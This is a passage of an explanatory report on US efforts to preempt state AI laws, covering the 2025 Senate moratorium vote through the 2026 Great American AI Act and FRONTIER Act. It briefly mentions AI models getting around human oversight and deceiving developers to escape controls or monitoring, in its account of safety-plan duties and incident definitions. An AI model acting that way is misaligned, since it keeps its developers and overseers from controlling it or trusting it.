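She also objected to the exemptions, which covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". She expected technology companies to use that phrase against almost any state law. She called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

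The Institute for Law and AI thought the phrase would defeat Blackburn's purpose. In comments that Cantwell's office collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the institute said the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, disagreed, telling Reason for *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* that the wider exemption made such laws more likely to survive. He may well have been right, since the new text at least named the kinds of law Blackburn cared about. But Blackburn had wanted Tennessee's act to be safe, and the state would still have had to defend it in court.

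On Monday 30 June the Senate began a "vote-a-rama", a marathon of votes on amendments, and Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) described Republicans as closer to keeping the provision. That night Blackburn backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*.

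The Senate took up the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Cruz told his colleagues that the compromise "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on opponents including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the head of a teachers' union, but did not mention the 17 Republican governors who had opposed the moratorium. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote.

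Blackburn replied that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitations of artists, while the states had acted. She asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate adopted her amendment 99–1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment and did not speak in the debate.

### How much the 99 votes mean

The tally overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz wrote the provision and still wanted it, yet he voted to strike it. After he withdrew the five-year compromise with Blackburn, which included exemptions, only the ten-year version was left in the bill. Senators who would have accepted the compromise could consistently vote against that version, and Republicans who liked it had nothing to gain by voting for it when it was sure to lose. Cruz had proposed a voice vote, which would have left no count,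 because, he said, "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

There is still good evidence that the provision would have lost a contested vote. Once Blackburn turned against the compromise, the 47 senators on the Democratic side and four Republicans, including her, made 51 votes to strike the provision. While she supported the compromise, opponents had only 50, and a tie defeats an amendment, as it had defeated one on school vouchers earlier that night. With her support, the compromise might have narrowly survived, though hardly "easily".

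Two more Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, co-sponsored the amendment to strike, which brings the likely total to 53. Neither had said publicly how she would have voted on the compromise, so Cruz may have lost their votes even before Blackburn abandoned it. He could have insisted on a vote on his amendment but gave up instead, which also suggests that he expected to lose. A small majority of senators probably opposed the provision as written, though most Republicans would probably have accepted some version of it.

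The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Despite the 99–1 vote, Guthrie said of preemption, "We're still gonna work it," according to Inside Privacy.

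## How has federal preemption been tried again, and where does it stand?

Republican leaders tried again within five months. On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said the House was "looking at" putting a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because Congress treats it as must-pass. President Trump backed the idea the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

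The defense bill is ordinary legislation, so the Byrd rule did not apply, but the ban would have needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, reported that the ban's form was unclear and that Republican leaders had shown little interest in pairing it with major new federal rules. Using the defense bill also bypassed Guthrie's committee, because the Armed Services Committees negotiate that bill.

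Much of the coalition that had fought the moratorium in the summer opposed preemption again. State attorneys general wrote to Congress again, as did more than 270 state lawmakers. About 80 House Democrats, including Trahan but not Pallone, signed a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). Opponents could now point to California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI developers. Anthropic had endorsed it and Meta had called it "a positive step", which made it harder to argue that the industry could not operate under state laws. But a company could accept SB 53 and still want Congress to replace all state rules, and OpenAI had praised the law as a path to "harmonization with the federal government".

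By 2 December Scalise had given up on putting preemption in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) notes that several Republican lawmakers and governors had opposed him, as had Democrats.

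### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and the views of federal agencies. It included no federal protections to replace the state laws it targeted.

The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for building its broadband network. This condition applied to the original fund, which is what Cantwell had warned about, whereas the one the Senate parliamentarian had cleared in the summer did not. In a letter written while the order was still a draft, Matsui objected that Congress had appropriated this money for broadband without attaching any condition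 about AI.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right, but the task force did not need that authority to sue. It was hard to find a federal law that the state laws conflicted with, because Congress had passed so little on AI. The task force could also argue that a state law burdened interstate commerce or violated the Constitution in some other way, and a court would have to decide that separately for each law.

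No court had settled the matter by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado AI Act, the law that industry disliked most, but Colorado rewrote it before any judge ruled, which left open whether the federal government could have forced the change. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had been unhappy with the original act since the day he signed it.

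The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took up another part of the order on 1 July. It voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced its act by then. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads the law, and a judge could disagree, so for now it would mainly give companies an argument to use in court. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

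### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

Lasting preemption needed a statute, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Guthrie backed it at once. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The recommendations had no legal force, and Republicans still needed Democratic votes in the Senate to enact them.

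Jay Obernolte, the main drafter of the 2025 moratorium, sought those votes by working with Lori Trahan, who had given the sharpest speech against it. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. Trahan had objected to a ban with nothing in return. The new draft would give companies relief from some state laws and would also impose federal duties on them.

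The preemption clause covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and expires after three years. It does not cover laws that apply to everyone, or laws about what happens after a model's release, such as how companies offer it and how people use it.

| | 2025 moratorium (House text) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
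| State laws covered | Any that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
| What states could not do | Enforce such laws | Pass, keep or enforce them |
| Exceptions | Laws with criminal penalties; laws that promote AI and generally applicable laws, in wording that might have saved almost none of them | Generally applicable laws; laws on the distribution and use of AI after release; powers the draft gives to states |
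| Federal rules in return | None | Safety plans, public reports, incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection |

The difference is clearest in the laws that the moratorium put in doubt. An attorney general could clearly have used California's Unfair Competition Law against a lender whose chatbot misstated an interest rate, because that law applies to all businesses. Virginia's right to sue over a fraudulent deepfake would also have survived, since it concerns what someone does with a finished tool. Colorado's original act, which the state replaced before it took effect, would have been a harder case. The draft would have left in place the act's duties on companies that use high-risk systems, but the act also put duties on the developers of those systems.

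The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, predicts legal disputes over that boundary. A state rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably stand. If the same law required the company to change how it trained or tested the model before release, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating development.

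The draft would also have been easier to defend constitutionally than the moratorium, because it included federal rules for private companies on the same subject, which section 43201 lacked. Its preemption clause was still worded as a prohibition on states, the kind of wording that raised the commandeering problem in *Murphy*.

### What developers would have had to do

The federal duties applied to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have gross revenue above $50 million. Most of the demanding duties applied only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

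The draft would have required a large developer to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of property damage. The plan would have had to explain how the company assessed that risk, protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and managed dangers from using a model internally, including the chance that the model would get around human oversight.

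Frontier developers of either size would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

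The strongest new requirement was regular audits. Within a year of enactment and every six months after that, each large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to check its compliance and judge whether its safety measures were good enough. The auditors would have had access to unredacted documents, and CAISI could have ordered extra audits after an incident.

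But the draft also ended CAISI's authority three years after enactment. If the first audits came at the one-year deadline, CAISI, which licensed the auditors and received their findings, would have had about two years left before Congress had to renew its authority.

The draft closely followed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content.

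The federal draft was stricter than state law in some ways. It set up a system of licensed auditors, which neither California nor New York had, and its definition of a critical safety incident did not require that anyone had already been harmed. But it gave companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois gave them 72 hours. Its definition also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state definitions included. A state that wanted stricter rules on these points would have had to wait three years or persuade Congress.

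### Objections from both sides

Safety groups objected to that loss of state power even though they wanted many of the duties in the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the bill turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call. His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

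The ACLU went further and said the bill could block anything from state privacy rules to antidiscrimination requirements. That claim seems too broad, given the exceptions for general laws and for the use of AI, though it could be true of rules written specifically for developers. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". State lawmakers told Congress in a 16 June letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws".

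NetChoice, a technology industry trade group, supported the effort in general but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so Obernolte and Trahan faced opposition to both parts of their bargain.

House Democrats had set up their own commission, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, in December 2025. Its three co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers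 thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee.

Pallone was an ex officio co-chair of the commission (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025), but the statement did not carry his name. His remarks on 5 March are a better guide to his own view. Guthrie's committee was marking up a set of bills that day on children's online safety, a subject Bilirakis's subcommittee handles.

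Pallone had spent months negotiating with Guthrie over those bills. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr* (Pallone, 2026), he complained that Republicans had dropped earlier wording on preemption, and that the new wording would not let states "pass stronger laws to do more to protect kids". He added that this mattered especially because AI was changing so quickly. Pallone was evidently willing to discuss a federal law that overrode some state rules, provided states could go beyond it. The Great American AI Act would not have met that condition for laws on developing models.

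### The FRONTIER Act drops its ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-safety part out of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with the same four colleagues. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors still promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws.

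But the preemption was narrower. Section 9(b) barred states from putting "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It left in place general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. California's law on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have overridden, probably fell outside all three areas.

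The House sent the bill to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Meanwhile, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other safety groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They also wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

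Trahan accepted the last of these demands on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Her revised FRONTIER Act provides for "floor preemption", which keeps state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and overrides weaker ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

His hesitation is understandable, because a floor gives companies much less of what Obernolte had been seeking since 2025. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. Someone would also have to decide which law is stronger. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But if the federal definition of an incident stayed as it was in the June draft, it would be broader than New York's in covering near misses and narrower in leaving out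 deceptive models. A court would then have to decide whether New York's law was "more protective" as a whole or compare the two laws point by point.

Two other proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that neither these proposals nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

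So far, the shift has been mainly among Democrats. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three bills, and Congress has passed none of them.

### Pallone's turn

Democrats take over the House and Senate on 3 January 2027, which will end Guthrie's time as committee chair and Bilirakis's as a subcommittee chair. Pallone is next in line to lead Energy and Commerce because a party's ranking member normally becomes chair when the party wins the House, but his colleagues still have to confirm him. In July, Siegel (2026) called him the potential next chair in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*.

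The AI measure Pallone has pushed hardest in public is a moratorium on building data centers. At a subcommittee markup on 24 June, he said he was "in favor of a national AI data center moratorium" until Congress could make sure that the centers did not harm air and water or raise power bills. The Office of Rep. Frank Pallone's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says that data centers' electricity use doubled between 2017 and 2023 and could pass 15% of national demand by 2030. A pause on construction would not affect state AI laws, but it would make the committee's relations with AI companies very different from what they were under Guthrie.

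Republicans control both chambers until January and could still try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, but they would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Scalise did. Democrats will also need 60 votes for their own bills, and Trump can veto what they pass. A veto is less certain than it looked in June, when the White House was wary of strict rules. Hashim and colleagues write that the administration now in effect approves advanced models before release and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

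Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. If Pallone becomes chair, he will decide whether it gets a markup and which preemption clause the committee starts from.
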